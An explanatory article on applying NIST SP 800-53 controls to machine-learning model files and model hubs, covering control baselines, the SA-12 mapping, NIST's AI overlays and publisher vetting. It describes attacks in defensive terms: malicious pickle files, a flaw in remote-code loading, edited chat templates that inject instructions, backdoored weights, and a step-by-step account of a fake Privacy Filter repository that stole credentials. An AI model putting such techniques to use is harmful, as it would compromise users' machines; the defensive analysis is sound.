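# Applying NIST SP 800-53 controls to machine-learning model files and model hubs

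## SP 800-53 controls, model files and model hubs

NIST Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, for information systems and the organizations that run them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes standards for federal computer security, first issued it in 2005. The current fifth revision, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), groups the controls into 20 families, including Access Control (AC), System and Information Integrity (SI) and Supply Chain Risk Management (SR). The controls include technical measures, such as scanning files for malicious code, as well as measures for policy, staffing and the physical security of buildings. NIST (2025) issued the current release, 5.2.0, in August 2025, mainly to improve the security of software updates and patches.

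NIST wrote the SP 800-53 catalogue for ordinary software, but many systems now contain a machine-learning model downloaded from a model hub. A model hub is a public service that hosts and distributes models, and the best known is Hugging Face. The catalogue's controls on malicious code, integrity and supply chain don't mention models, but they still apply because a downloaded model is a set of files from an outside source. The largest of those files contain learned numbers and no program, so an organization has to work out what each control requires for them.

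The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Office of Management and Budget Circular A-130 make SP 800-53 controls mandatory for federal information systems, including those that contractors run for agencies. National security systems have separate selection rules that draw on the same controls. NIST also encourages state and local governments and private companies to use the controls. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that contractors must implement SP 800-53 under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for government use. It also says that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade.

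### How a control is built

A control has a statement, a discussion, a list of related controls, a set of enhancements and a list of references. Only the statement and any enhancements the organization selects are requirements. The discussion explains the control's purpose and often gives examples, which organizations may use as needed.

SI-7, which covers software, firmware and information integrity, is a typical control. Its current wording, reproduced in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, requires an organization to use integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes to certain software, firmware and information, and to take certain actions when it detects one. The control leaves blanks, called organization-defined parameters, where the organization fills in the items to check and the actions to take. Some blanks accept any answer (an "assignment"), while others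 offer a set of options (a "selection"). The chosen values become part of the control, and an assessor judges the system against the completed statement.

An agency that fills in the SI-7 blank with only "operating system files" could pass its assessment without ever checking a model file. FedRAMP used to prescribe many of the values for such blanks for cloud providers. It removed most of them in the rules that took effect in July 2026 and now expects providers to set their own, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

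A control enhancement adds to the base control or strengthens it, and has a number in brackets. SI-7(1), for example, requires checking the integrity of listed items at chosen times, such as startup. An organization cannot select an enhancement without also selecting the base control, and a higher number does not mean a stronger measure. NIST never reuses the number of a withdrawn control, so SA-12, the old supply chain control, is still listed, with a pointer to its replacements in the SR family.

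### Impact levels, baselines and authorization

To choose controls, an agency first rates the harm that its system could cause through a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, with a separate rating for each. Under NIST's definition of *potential impact*, a low rating means that the loss would have a limited adverse effect, a moderate rating a serious one, and a high rating a severe or catastrophic one. The highest of the three ratings becomes the impact level of the whole system, a rule known as the high water mark. An assistant that answers questions from public documents might rate low for confidentiality and still be a moderate-impact system, because wrong answers could do serious harm.

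Each impact level has a baseline, a starting set of controls that NIST lists in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. The organization then tailors the baseline by setting the values that the controls leave open and adding controls where the risk requires them. It may also remove controls if it records a defensible reason. FedRAMP has its own baselines for cloud services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), its classes B, C and D have replaced the labels low, moderate and high, and a new class A is an entry stage. SI-3, the control on malicious code, applies in classes B, C and D. SI-7 applies only in C and D, so a class B provider need not check the integrity of any file under SI-7 unless it adds that control.

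NIST's baselines also depend on assumptions about threats. For example, they do not account for advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay inside an organization for a long time. An organization that expects such attackers will probably need more controls than its baseline contains.

An overlay is a published set of additions and changes that adapts a control baseline to one kind of system, and NIST is writing several for AI. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". It lists model weights and configuration settings among the components the overlays will address. The overlays are still in development, so each organization currently interprets the controls itself.

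The process leads to an authorization to operate. NIST's *authorization to operate* entry defines this as a senior official's decision to let the system run and explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of controls. FedRAMP certification of a cloud service does not replace this authorization, and FedRAMP changed its vocabulary partly because so many people thought it did. If the system includes a downloaded model, the official who signs also accepts the risk of that model.

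### What a model repository contains

Each model on a hub has its own folder, called the model repository. One fairly ordinary example, Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, has 18 entries in its file list.

| Files | What they do |
|---|---|
| Three numbered `model-….safetensors` files | Hold the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | Records which of the three files holds which weights |
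| `config.json` | Describes the model's architecture, so that the loading software can build it |
| `generation_config.json` | Sets defaults for producing text |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`, `special_tokens_map.json` | Convert text into the units the model processes, and define markers such as the start of a sentence |
| `chat_template.jinja` | Sets how a conversation becomes the model's input |
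| Four files in the folders `original` and `metal` | Hold the model again, packaged for other software |
| `README.md`, `LICENSE`, `USAGE_POLICY` | Describe the model and the terms of use |
| `.gitattributes` | Tells the hub's version control how to store large files |

An inventory entry that reads "the weights" would be ambiguous here, because the repository holds them in more than one form. A system also loads files other than the weights. In this example, a 331-line chat template shapes every conversation before the model receives it. Somebody who edited the template could add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. A wrong vocabulary file would also garble the input, even if the weights were unchanged. The term "model files" therefore covers everything in the repository that the system loads.

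Some repositories also contain program code. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, looks up the `model_type` in `config.json` and normally finds a matching implementation of its own. For an unfamiliar architecture, the configuration can instead point to Python files in the repository (jifengwu2k, 2026, *Hugging Face Model Repositories*). If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads and runs those files. vLLM, a program that serves language models, works in much the same way, according to its documentation page *huggingface integration*. Hugging Face advises users to always read such files before running them.

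Even a configuration file with no Python beside it can be dangerous if the loading software has a flaw. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists one such flaw in how Transformers handled configuration attributes (*CVE-2026-4372*). When a victim loaded a model in the documented way, an attacker could run downloaded code despite the `trust_remote_code` setting, with no visible sign. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a less serious one in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, where the library wrote remote Python files to the local disk before checking whether the user had consented.

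Model weights are commonly stored as pickle, safetensors or GGUF files. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run code when a program loads it. Safetensors stores only numbers and a description of their layout. GGUF packs a model, its settings and its chat template into a single file for running locally. Hugging Face's *Loading models* (2025) calls pickle insecure and explains that Transformers loads safetensors files when a repository has them. Otherwise it can fall back to pickle, unless the user sets an option that makes loading fail when no safetensors file is present.

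### Hashes, manifests, signatures and revisions

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Matching hashes show only that two copies are identical, and the check is only as reliable as the reference hash. If the reference hash is stored beside the file on the hub, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other.

Users can check some ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the published file. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that this check fails for model weights because nobody can reproduce a training run bit for bit. A matching hash cannot establish that the weights came from the training process their publisher describes.

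A manifest is a list of files and their hashes. It extends the check from one file to a whole repository and reveals added or missing files. For example, a new Python file would have no entry, even if every older file still matched. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for a file or manifest. It cannot show that the signer was honest, examined the file carefully, or still had sole control of the key.

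A revision is one saved state of a repository, with its own identifier. Hubs also accept a name such as `main`, which refers to the newest state. This is a common default. Modular's *HuggingFaceRepo* documentation, for example, lists `main` as the default revision for its loading tool. The same line of code can then fetch different files on different days. Pinning the download to one exact revision prevents this, and Hugging Face recommends it for repositories with custom code. Pinning identifies which state of the repository the organization chose, but it doesn't show that the state was a good one.

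### Three questions about a model file

SI-3 requires protection against malicious code where files enter and leave a system, and scans of files from outside sources as users download, open or execute them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure that researchers had found roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face with payloads that ran code on any machine that loaded them.

SI-7 covers checking whether a model file has changed. The check requires an approved version for comparison, which in practice means a hash or manifest that the organization recorded earlier and stored safely.

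The SR family now covers who supplied a file and whether they can be relied on, which SA-12 used to cover. As reproduced in FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)*, SR-4 requires an organization to document and maintain the provenance (recorded origin and history) of listed components. SR-6 requires it to review the risks that come with its suppliers, and SR-11 requires it to keep counterfeit components out.

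A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an agency might approve a model from a laboratory it has vetted and record the hash of the weights file.

- An unknown account uploads an altered copy in safetensors format, and an employee downloads it by mistake. A scanner finds no harmful code, because there is none. The hash differs from the approved one, and nobody has vetted the supplier.
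- Another employee takes a pickle file from a stranger's repository and records its hash on arrival. The file matches that hash every day afterwards, so it passes the integrity check. It has also contained a malicious payload since before the download, and the stranger is still a stranger.
- An attacker steals the laboratory's password and replaces the weights with a pickle file that carries a payload. The agency's review of the supplier was sound and the file comes from the supplier's own account. A scan and a hash comparison would both fail.

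A file could also pass all three checks and still misbehave, because the laboratory's own training data may have taught the model something harmful. No scanner would find code in such a file, and reading the weights would not help much. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone, from scripts and templates, which a reviewer can understand by reading them.

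## Choosing the controls, and what replaced SA-12

SP 800-53 used to have a dedicated control for supply chain security, SA-12, Supply Chain Protection. The Revision 4 text, which Cloudaware's *SA-12 SUPPLY CHAIN PROTECTION* reproduces, required an organization to protect its systems against supply chain threats with safeguards it chose, as part of a broad security strategy. Revision 5 withdrew SA-12 and introduced the SR family, which NIST lists among that revision's most significant changes. An organization with older paperwork therefore has to map SA-12 to current controls before applying them to a downloaded model.

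### Where each part of SA-12 went

NIST lists where SA-12 and each of its 15 enhancements went. "Moved" means that the requirement now has its own number elsewhere, and "incorporated" means that it is now part of another control. The right-hand column gives one interpretation of how each replacement applies to a downloaded model.

| Part of SA-12 | Destination in Revision 5 | For a downloaded model |
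|---|---|---|
| Base control | Incorporated into the SR family | Managing the risk from hubs, publishers and files |
| (1) Acquisition strategies, tools and methods | Moved to SR-5 | Rules on how staff may obtain models |
| (2) Supplier reviews | Moved to SR-6 | Reviewing the publisher and the hub |
| (3) Trusted shipping and warehousing | Incorporated into SR-3 | Protecting the download and the stored copy |
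| (4) Diversity of suppliers | Moved to SR-3(1) | Having more than one source of suitable models |
| (5) Limitation of harm | Moved to SR-3(2) | Making the organization's sources harder to identify and target |
| (6) Minimizing procurement time | Incorporated into SR-5(1) | Keeping a local copy in case the hub removes the model |
| (7) Assessments before selection, acceptance or update | Moved to SR-5(2) | Examining a model before first use and before each new revision |
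| (8) Use of all-source intelligence | Incorporated into RA-3(2) | Using threat reports about hubs and publishers in the risk assessment |
| (9) Operations security | Moved to SR-7 | Keeping details of the models in use from attackers |
| (10) Validate as genuine and not altered | Moved to SR-4(3) | Checking hashes and signatures on arrival |
| (11) Penetration testing and analysis | Moved to SR-6(1) | Testing the model, or the process that delivers it |
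| (12) Inter-organizational agreements | Moved to SR-8 | Arranging for the publisher to report a compromise |
| (13) Critical information system components | Incorporated into MA-6 and RA-9 | Identifying models the system cannot do without, and planning to replace them |
| (14) Identity and traceability | Moved to SR-4(1) and SR-4(2) | Giving each publisher and each copy of a model a unique identifier |
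| (15) Processes to address weaknesses or deficiencies | Incorporated into SR-3 | A process for fixing the problems that these steps reveal |

SR-3 is the closest successor to the base control. It also has the organization choose its own controls against supply chain risk. But a security plan that only replaced "SA-12" with "SR-3" would lose most of the specific requirements. For example, an organization that relied on SA-12(10) to justify checking a model on arrival now needs SR-4(3).

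People still cite SA-12 partly because other documents refer to it. Cloudaware's page links the control to entries in version 1.1 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risk. An organization that built its paperwork on that version may well have copied the number. Old system security plans are another likely reason. trackr.live's *SR — Supply Chain Risk Management* uses the term "Rev 4 ghosts" for withdrawn controls that old plans still cite, though its example is the Access Control family.

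Copies of the older text remain online too, and their cross-references can lead to the wrong Revision 5 control. According to STIG Viewer, SA-12(4), on diversity of suppliers, was incorporated into SA-12(13). Revision 5 moves SA-12(4) to SR-3(1) but SA-12(13) to MA-6 and RA-9, so following the older reference leads to controls on maintenance and criticality. myctrl.tools' *SA-12(6)—Supply Chain Protection* likewise points to SA-12(1), which leads to SR-5 instead of SR-5(1). It is safer to start from the Revision 5 entry for the exact enhancement. An assessor can't judge a system against SA-12, because the current catalogue has no requirement under that number.

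### Which controls each baseline contains

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the non-profit research organization MITRE for applying SP 800-53 to AI systems, lists the NIST baselines for 18 base controls in the SI and SR families. All 18 match FedRAMP's classes, which independently supports matching classes B, C and D to NIST's low, moderate and high baselines. However, FedRAMP sets its own baselines, so an agency should check NIST's lists for a system that it runs itself.

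The table shows the controls most relevant to model files, as FedRAMP lists them for the SI and SR families using catalogue release 5.2.0.

| Control | Class B (low) | Class C (moderate) | Class D (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SR-3, supply chain controls and processes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SR-5, acquisition strategies, tools and methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
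| SR-8, notification agreements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SR-10, inspection for tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7 and SI-7(1), integrity and integrity checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| SI-10, validation of information inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| SR-6, supplier assessments and reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7(5), automated response to integrity violations | No | No | Yes |
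| SI-7(15), code authentication | No | No | Yes |
| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | No | No | Yes |
| SI-3(8), detection of unauthorized commands | No | No | No |
| SI-7(6), cryptographic protection | No | No | No |
| SI-10(5), trusted sources and approved formats | No | No | No |
| SR-4, provenance | No | No | No |
| SR-4(3), validation as genuine and not altered | No | No | No |
| SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance or update | No | No | No |
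| SR-6(1), testing and analysis | No | No | No |

A few configuration management controls also matter. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* includes the component inventory (CM-8) in all three security baselines. CM-7(5), which lets only authorized software run, is in the moderate and high baselines. CM-14, which covers signed components, is not in any of the three.

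The parts of SA-12 that remain in the baselines mostly concern processes, contracts and suppliers. The parts that concern examining or tracing the delivered item, SR-4(1), SR-4(2), SR-4(3), SR-5(2) and SR-6(1), are not in any class. A class C provider could therefore review a model's publisher thoroughly under SR-6 without establishing that the file it received came from that publisher.

The gap is wider in class B. A class B provider that downloads a safetensors model from a hub has to scan the file under SI-3, but the scan will probably find nothing because the format holds no code. The provider doesn't have to check the file's hash under SI-7, record its origin under SR-4, or assess it before use under SR-5(2). It could pass its assessment without knowing which revision of the model it runs, unless its inventory records the revision.

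Two controls in class B could narrow the gap if the provider filled in their blanks with models in mind. SR-10 requires providers to inspect listed components for tampering, and the list could include model files. The anti-counterfeit policy under SR-11 could cover an altered copy of a well-known model published under a similar name. Under FedRAMP's guidance on SR-3, providers should also document supply chain custody, but the guidance refers to "devices". A provider might reasonably extend the practice to models, although an assessor would find it hard to insist on this.

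The absence of SI-7(6) matters less, but it's still worth correcting. SI-7 requires integrity verification tools but doesn't say they must use cryptography, so a simple checksum, which detects accidental damage, would arguably satisfy it. An attacker can alter a file so that its simple checksum still matches, but this isn't practical with a modern cryptographic hash. Selecting SI-7(6) removes the ambiguity with little extra work.

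An organization that loads files from strangers has good reason to add provenance and cryptographic checks to its baseline, but someone has to decide to add them. Their absence from the baseline doesn't mean that NIST considers them unnecessary.

### NIST's overlay project

An overlay could standardize these additions for AI systems. NIST proposed a series of such overlays in a concept paper in August 2025. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the existing controls as a common foundation for managing AI risks, with methods similar to those for "any type of software".

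In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for a workshop, along with a plan for five reports. NISTIR 8605 would explain the method, and four companion volumes would cover particular uses:

- 8605A, using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- 8605B, adapting and using generative AI
- 8605C, controls for AI developers
- 8605D, AI agents

NIST intended to publish drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

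When NIST last updated the project's page, on 20 October 2026, neither draft had appeared there. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still offers the January outline for download. NIST renamed the project that day but did not change earlier documents, so the outline still has the old name, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

The outline covers only predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. Guidance on downloaded language models would belong mainly in 8605B, which is planned for later. The outline also assumes the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, although NIST said it would revisit this assumption. A low-impact system that followed only the overlay could miss controls that the overlay assumes are already in place.

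The outline works through 11 controls as examples and lists 48 more as candidates. SI-3, SI-7, SI-7(5), SR-4 and SR-11 are only candidates, so the outline has no guidance on applying them. For a moderate-impact system, SI-7(5) and SR-4 would be new requirements. The other three are already in the baseline, so the overlay could only adapt them.

Some of the worked examples are still useful for model files. Under CM-2, on baseline configuration, the outline covers model configuration artifacts, which would presumably include files such as `config.json`. RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, leaves a blank for when to scan, and the outline suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. But none of the 11 examples deals specifically with a model file downloaded from a hub.

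The outline's treatment of SI-3(8) differs from the control's text. The control requires an organization to detect listed operating system commands through the kernel application programming interface, which programs use to make requests to the core of the operating system. The organization must then issue a warning, record the command, prevent it, or combine these responses. The control therefore covers what a program tries to do on the machine.

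The outline mainly discusses what people submit to the model. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as other software checks for SQL injection (database commands hidden in ordinary input). It also treats a submitted command as significant even if the system could never execute it, because an attacker may learn something from the response. Kernel monitoring would not detect such a command.

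The difference matters when a malicious pickle file starts a shell command during loading. Monitoring of the kind SI-3(8) describes may catch the command, but a filter on user input can't, because the payload arrives in the model file and may run before any user types anything. The outline also mentions disabling malicious code more generally, so it may be meant to cover both kinds of protection. It changes only the discussion, not the requirement, so an organization that selects SI-3(8) still has to monitor commands at the kernel.

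### SAFE-AI and the Defense Department guide

MITRE published SAFE-AI in April 2025, before NIST's concept paper, to fill what it saw as a gap in federal guidance. SAFE-AI divides an AI system into the environment (infrastructure and networks), the AI platform, the models and the data, and matches threats to controls for each part. Kressel and colleagues list 100 controls that they recommend including in an AI system's security plan. Their list leaves the NIST baseline blank for 15 of these, including SR-4, so a high-impact system already has most of the controls in SAFE-AI.

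The framework connects SI-3 and SI-7 to model files much more directly than NIST's outline does. For the threat of "backdoor and malware insertion", it assigns both to models, together with system monitoring (SI-4) and protection of stored information (SC-28). It separately lists pre-trained models from outside suppliers, where an attacker could insert malicious code, and assigns them SR-1 to SR-6, SR-8 and the organization's supply chain strategy (PM-30). It also notes that a trusted source may have been compromised without knowing it, in which case careful sourcing would not help.

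SAFE-AI is less helpful on insecure deserialization. A pickle payload runs during deserialization, when a program rebuilds objects from a stored file. The framework's heading for this threat mentions embedding and executing remote code, but the description underneath is mostly about prompt attacks on language models, with a further remark about rule-based systems. The only control it assigns for models is SI-10, the validation of information inputs. A team that looked up pickle risks under this heading might filter its users' prompts and leave the model file unchecked.

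SI-10 is a defensible choice because a model file is an input to the program that loads it. SI-10(5) would suit this reading well because it restricts inputs to trusted sources or approved formats, so an organization could use it to approve safetensors and exclude pickle. SI-10(5) isn't among SAFE-AI's 100 controls, but NIST's outline lists it as a candidate.

The Department of Defense (DoD) presents its own guide as tailoring guidance and best practice, and lets each part of the department decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible (DoD, 2025). The guide takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, which sets the rules for selecting controls for national security systems. The department applies those rules to all its systems. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems in operation, but the department expects organizations to use it in their annual control reviews.

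The guide's controls include SI-7, SA-11(1) and SR-8. The last two are difficult to apply to a model from a public hub. SA-11(1) has the organization require the developer to perform static code analysis, which examines code without running it. This could work for Python files in a model repository, but safetensors weights contain no code to analyse. An organization that downloads a free model also rarely has any means of requiring anything from its developer. SR-8 involves agreements with suppliers about notification of compromises, and an anonymous uploader is unlikely to sign one. Since SR-8 is in all three FedRAMP classes, cloud providers have to deal with this problem whether or not they consult the guide.

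All three documents include SI-7, so the case for checking the integrity of models is fairly secure. Beyond that they differ in several ways:

- **Malicious code in a model.** SAFE-AI assigns SI-3 to models outright. NIST's outline lists SI-3 without guidance and develops SI-3(8), largely as a check on inputs.
- **Counterfeit models.** SAFE-AI applies SR-11 to the AI platform and not to models, and it treats signed components (CM-14) similarly. NIST lists SR-11 as a candidate for the AI system as a whole.
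- **Hash checks.** SAFE-AI's interview questions place hash checks on weights under SI-10, although its own list also applies SI-7 to models. SI-7 is the more natural place, because its text is about unauthorized changes.

Part of the difference comes from the list of attacks each document started with. NIST built its outline on its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, while SAFE-AI and the DoD guide rely on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of tactics and techniques against AI systems. But different lists don't explain why NIST and MITRE both turned to user input when they discussed unauthorized command execution. Prompt attacks were the prominent new problem, and both documents probably gave them more space and older problems with files less. Until NIST publishes its drafts, an organization can use the mappings as checklists, but it should read each control's text before relying on a mapping's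 description of it.

### Whether weights are software, information or a component

Many controls apply only to "software", "information" or "system components", so an organization has to decide which of these terms covers its weights. Official sources don't settle the question. Kressel and colleagues define an AI model as "a software program and its algorithms". NIST's overlay project page counts weights as system components. The DoD guide's definition of an AI system combines the existing definitions of a system and a system component.

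For some controls the answer makes no difference. SI-3 covers files from external sources, whatever they contain. SI-7 covers software, firmware and information together, as does SI-7(6). SR-4 covers components and their associated data. Other controls are narrower:

| If weights count as | Controls that then apply to them |
|---|---|
| Software | SI-2 (testing updates before installation), SI-7(12) (verifying user-installed software), SI-7(15) (authenticating software before installation), CM-7(5) (running only authorized software), CM-11 (user-installed software) |
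| Information | SI-10 and SI-10(5) (validating and restricting inputs), SI-12 (managing and retaining information), SC-28 (protecting stored information) |
| A system component | CM-8 (inventory), SR-4(3) (validation as genuine), SR-5(2) (assessment before acceptance), SR-10 (inspection for tampering), SR-11 (keeping out counterfeits) |

The argument for treating weights as software is that replacing them can change a system's behaviour as much as replacing a program would, so it makes sense to put the change through the same testing and approval. The classification directly affects class D, where SI-7(15) requires cryptographic authentication of listed software and firmware before installation. An organization that decides weights aren't software can leave them off that list.

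On the other hand, MITRE's definition doesn't fit a safetensors file very well, because the loading software receives the input and produces the output. Calling the weights software would also bring in controls that nobody can meaningfully carry out on them, such as static code analysis. Treating the weights as information avoids this problem and brings in the controls on stored information, which protect weights that contain sensitive material from training. But this classification alone would leave out the inventory and most of the supply chain controls.

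"System component" is probably the most useful classification for weights. A model has a publisher, a version and a date of acceptance, and the component controls deal with these. This classification is also compatible with the others, since a component can consist of information and still need the organization's software approval process. The organization can put weights on the list for SI-7(15) or CM-7(5) without resolving what they are.

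The decision should cover each type of file, because a model repository contains several. Python files are software by any definition. It is safer to treat a pickle file as software too, because it can carry code even if its publisher intended it only to store weights. A chat template is text, but it should have the same change control as the weights.

The security plan should record the decision. Otherwise, the team that approves software may leave a model out because it regards weights as data, and the team that manages data may leave it out because it arrived with the software, so nobody approves the model.

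### Additions for a moderate-impact system

A moderate-impact system already has SI-3, SI-7, SR-6, SR-11 and the other class C controls in the table above. If it loads models from a public hub, there is a good case for adding four more:

- SR-4, with every model file and its revision among the listed items, so that the organization knows where each one came from.
- SR-4(3), with hash and signature checks as the chosen controls, so that somebody verifies a model when it arrives.
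- SR-5(2), so that an assessment takes place before first use and again before each update.
- SI-7(6), so that the integrity check has to be cryptographic.

SI-10(5) is a sensible fifth choice for an organization that wants to formally require its approved formats. SI-3(8) takes more work because it involves monitoring at the operating-system level. It is most worthwhile where a system still loads pickle files or runs code from a model repository. A system that loads only safetensors weights with its own reviewed software would probably benefit more from work on SR-4 and SR-5(2).

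## Vetting the publisher and the repository before download

SR-6 requires an organization to assess and review the risks posed by its suppliers and what they supply, at a frequency it chooses. The reviewer can send an ordinary vendor a questionnaire and use the contract to insist on answers. A free model usually comes without a contract, so the reviewer has to rely on public evidence, much of which the publisher wrote.

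### Applying the controls without a contract

The contract tools that SR-5 mentions are mostly unavailable for models downloaded from a hub, but an organization can decide where its staff may get models. For example, it could allow downloads only from a list of approved accounts, or have one team handle all downloads.

The organization could also get the model through a company it has a contract with. Hugging Face (2026) offers a selection of models on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft keeps copies of the weights in its own cloud, and it builds and scans the software that runs them. The contract gives the organization somebody to question when something goes wrong, but it doesn't bind the model's original developer, so the organization still has to assess the developer.

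SR-3 is the natural place to document the vetting process because it requires the organization to record its chosen controls in a plan. The plan should list the checks, who performs them and who can approve an exception. A class B provider, to which SR-6 does not apply, can put the whole review under SR-3.

If the organization treats imitations of well-known models as counterfeits under SR-11, it also has to report them, and it can choose to report them to the source of the counterfeit. That makes sense if the source is a distributor who was deceived, but if it is an impersonator, the hub's security team and the real developer are better choices. SR-11(1), an enhancement that applies in all three FedRAMP classes, requires the organization to train chosen staff to detect counterfeits, explicitly including software. Engineers who pick models from a hub should receive this training.

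A yearly SR-6 review may suit a large vendor, but a hub account can change hands overnight. It is safer to review a model before first downloading it, before downloading each new revision, and whenever the repository changes owner.

### Who could have altered the model

Several parties may have handled a model before it reaches the organization. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, points out in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) that different teams typically handle a language model's initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that they store it in separate places in between. Each party could alter different things:

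| Party | What it could alter |
|---|---|
| Original developer | The training data, the weights and every other file |
| Fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further | The weights, and any other file in the new repository |
| Converter, who changes the format or compresses the weights | Every weight, plus any settings and chat template packed into the new file |
| Hub operator | Any stored file, and the repository that a name leads to |
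| Cloud catalogue that takes models from a hub | Which copy of the model the customer receives |

The converter is easy to overlook. People often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. The resulting file differs from the developer's throughout, so the hashes can't match, and comparing them can't reveal whether the converter changed anything else. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that changes to a few weights may have little noticeable effect until they pass some threshold, after which they can alter a model's behaviour dramatically.

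The hub's own tools also belong in the review. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reports that researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a way to abuse Hugging Face's tool for converting models to safetensors and hijack the models. A file in a safer format can still come from an unsafe conversion. An organization that converts the developer's original files itself has one fewer party to vet.

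### Confirming the account, and the privacy-filter case

The reviewer should start at the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub. That link shows that whoever controls the website vouches for the account. A link from the hub to the website doesn't show this, because anybody can link to a famous company. Searching the hub by name is also unreliable. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* describes "namesquatting", in which attackers register names that resemble or exactly match those of known organizations.

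To defeat this check, an attacker would have to take over the developer's website or hub account, which is much harder than registering a new name. If the developer provides a signature, it adds evidence that doesn't depend on the website or the account.

A case from May 2026 shows why the direction of the link matters. In late April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and redacts personal information in text, as `openai/privacy-filter` (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified malicious code in another repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. Its model card (the page that describes a model) copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

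HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traces the attack step by step:

1. The copied instructions differed from OpenAI's in one place. They told users to clone the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux or macOS.
2. The Python script first ran decoy code that imitated a model in training. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum.
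3. That function turned off a security check on encrypted connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site.
4. The script passed the command to PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, in a hidden window. On Linux and macOS this step failed silently.
5. On Windows, the command led to further downloads and finally to a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files.

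Because the command came from an outside site, the attackers could change the payload without changing the repository. Pinning the revision would not have helped a user who ran the script.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first name and a surname followed by three digits. This is strong evidence that most of the likes were fake but weaker evidence about the downloads, so the number of real victims is unknown.

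HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, `anthfu`, with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. They were uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery, and labelled as versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular models. Hugging Face removed the copy of Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it, but a reviewer who had started from OpenAI's own site would have had no reason to visit the copy.

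### Account age, history and popularity

An account's age doesn't show who controls it now. An attacker can buy or steal an old account, or create one and wait for it to age. A new account isn't necessarily suspicious, since every genuine publisher starts with one.

JFrog, a software security company, found that attackers in November 2026 were using 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories to promote game cheats, bots and similar tools. Spaces are hosted pages that normally run AI demos but can also serve ordinary web pages. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), the newest wave added a repository roughly every half minute for about 11 hours. In the example JFrog analysed, the links led to a page that told visitors to paste a command into Windows or download an installer, which contained a program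 built to steal passwords and gaming sessions. Nobody has established how many people ran it.

An age check would have caught the GitHub accounts, which dated from mid-November. To make the new repositories look trustworthy, the accounts starred one another's repositories about 340,000 times, or roughly 200 stars per repository. The 175 Hugging Face accounts would probably have passed an age check, because most dated from 2025. JFrog thinks the attackers had hijacked some of these.

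TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* notes that all of the Spaces appeared on the same day, which is about 20 per account. A reviewer who checked only an account's creation date would miss this, but the list of recent activity would make it fairly obvious.

The campaign targeted gamers, not organizations choosing models. The same accounts held 201 model repositories, but some of these contained copies of the lure pages and others were empty. The findings show how easily attackers can create accounts and make repositories look popular, but they don't measure how many models on the hub are malicious. TechRadar reported that Hugging Face had disabled the Spaces and that GitHub was still investigating. GitHub had already removed an earlier wave of about 500 repositories.

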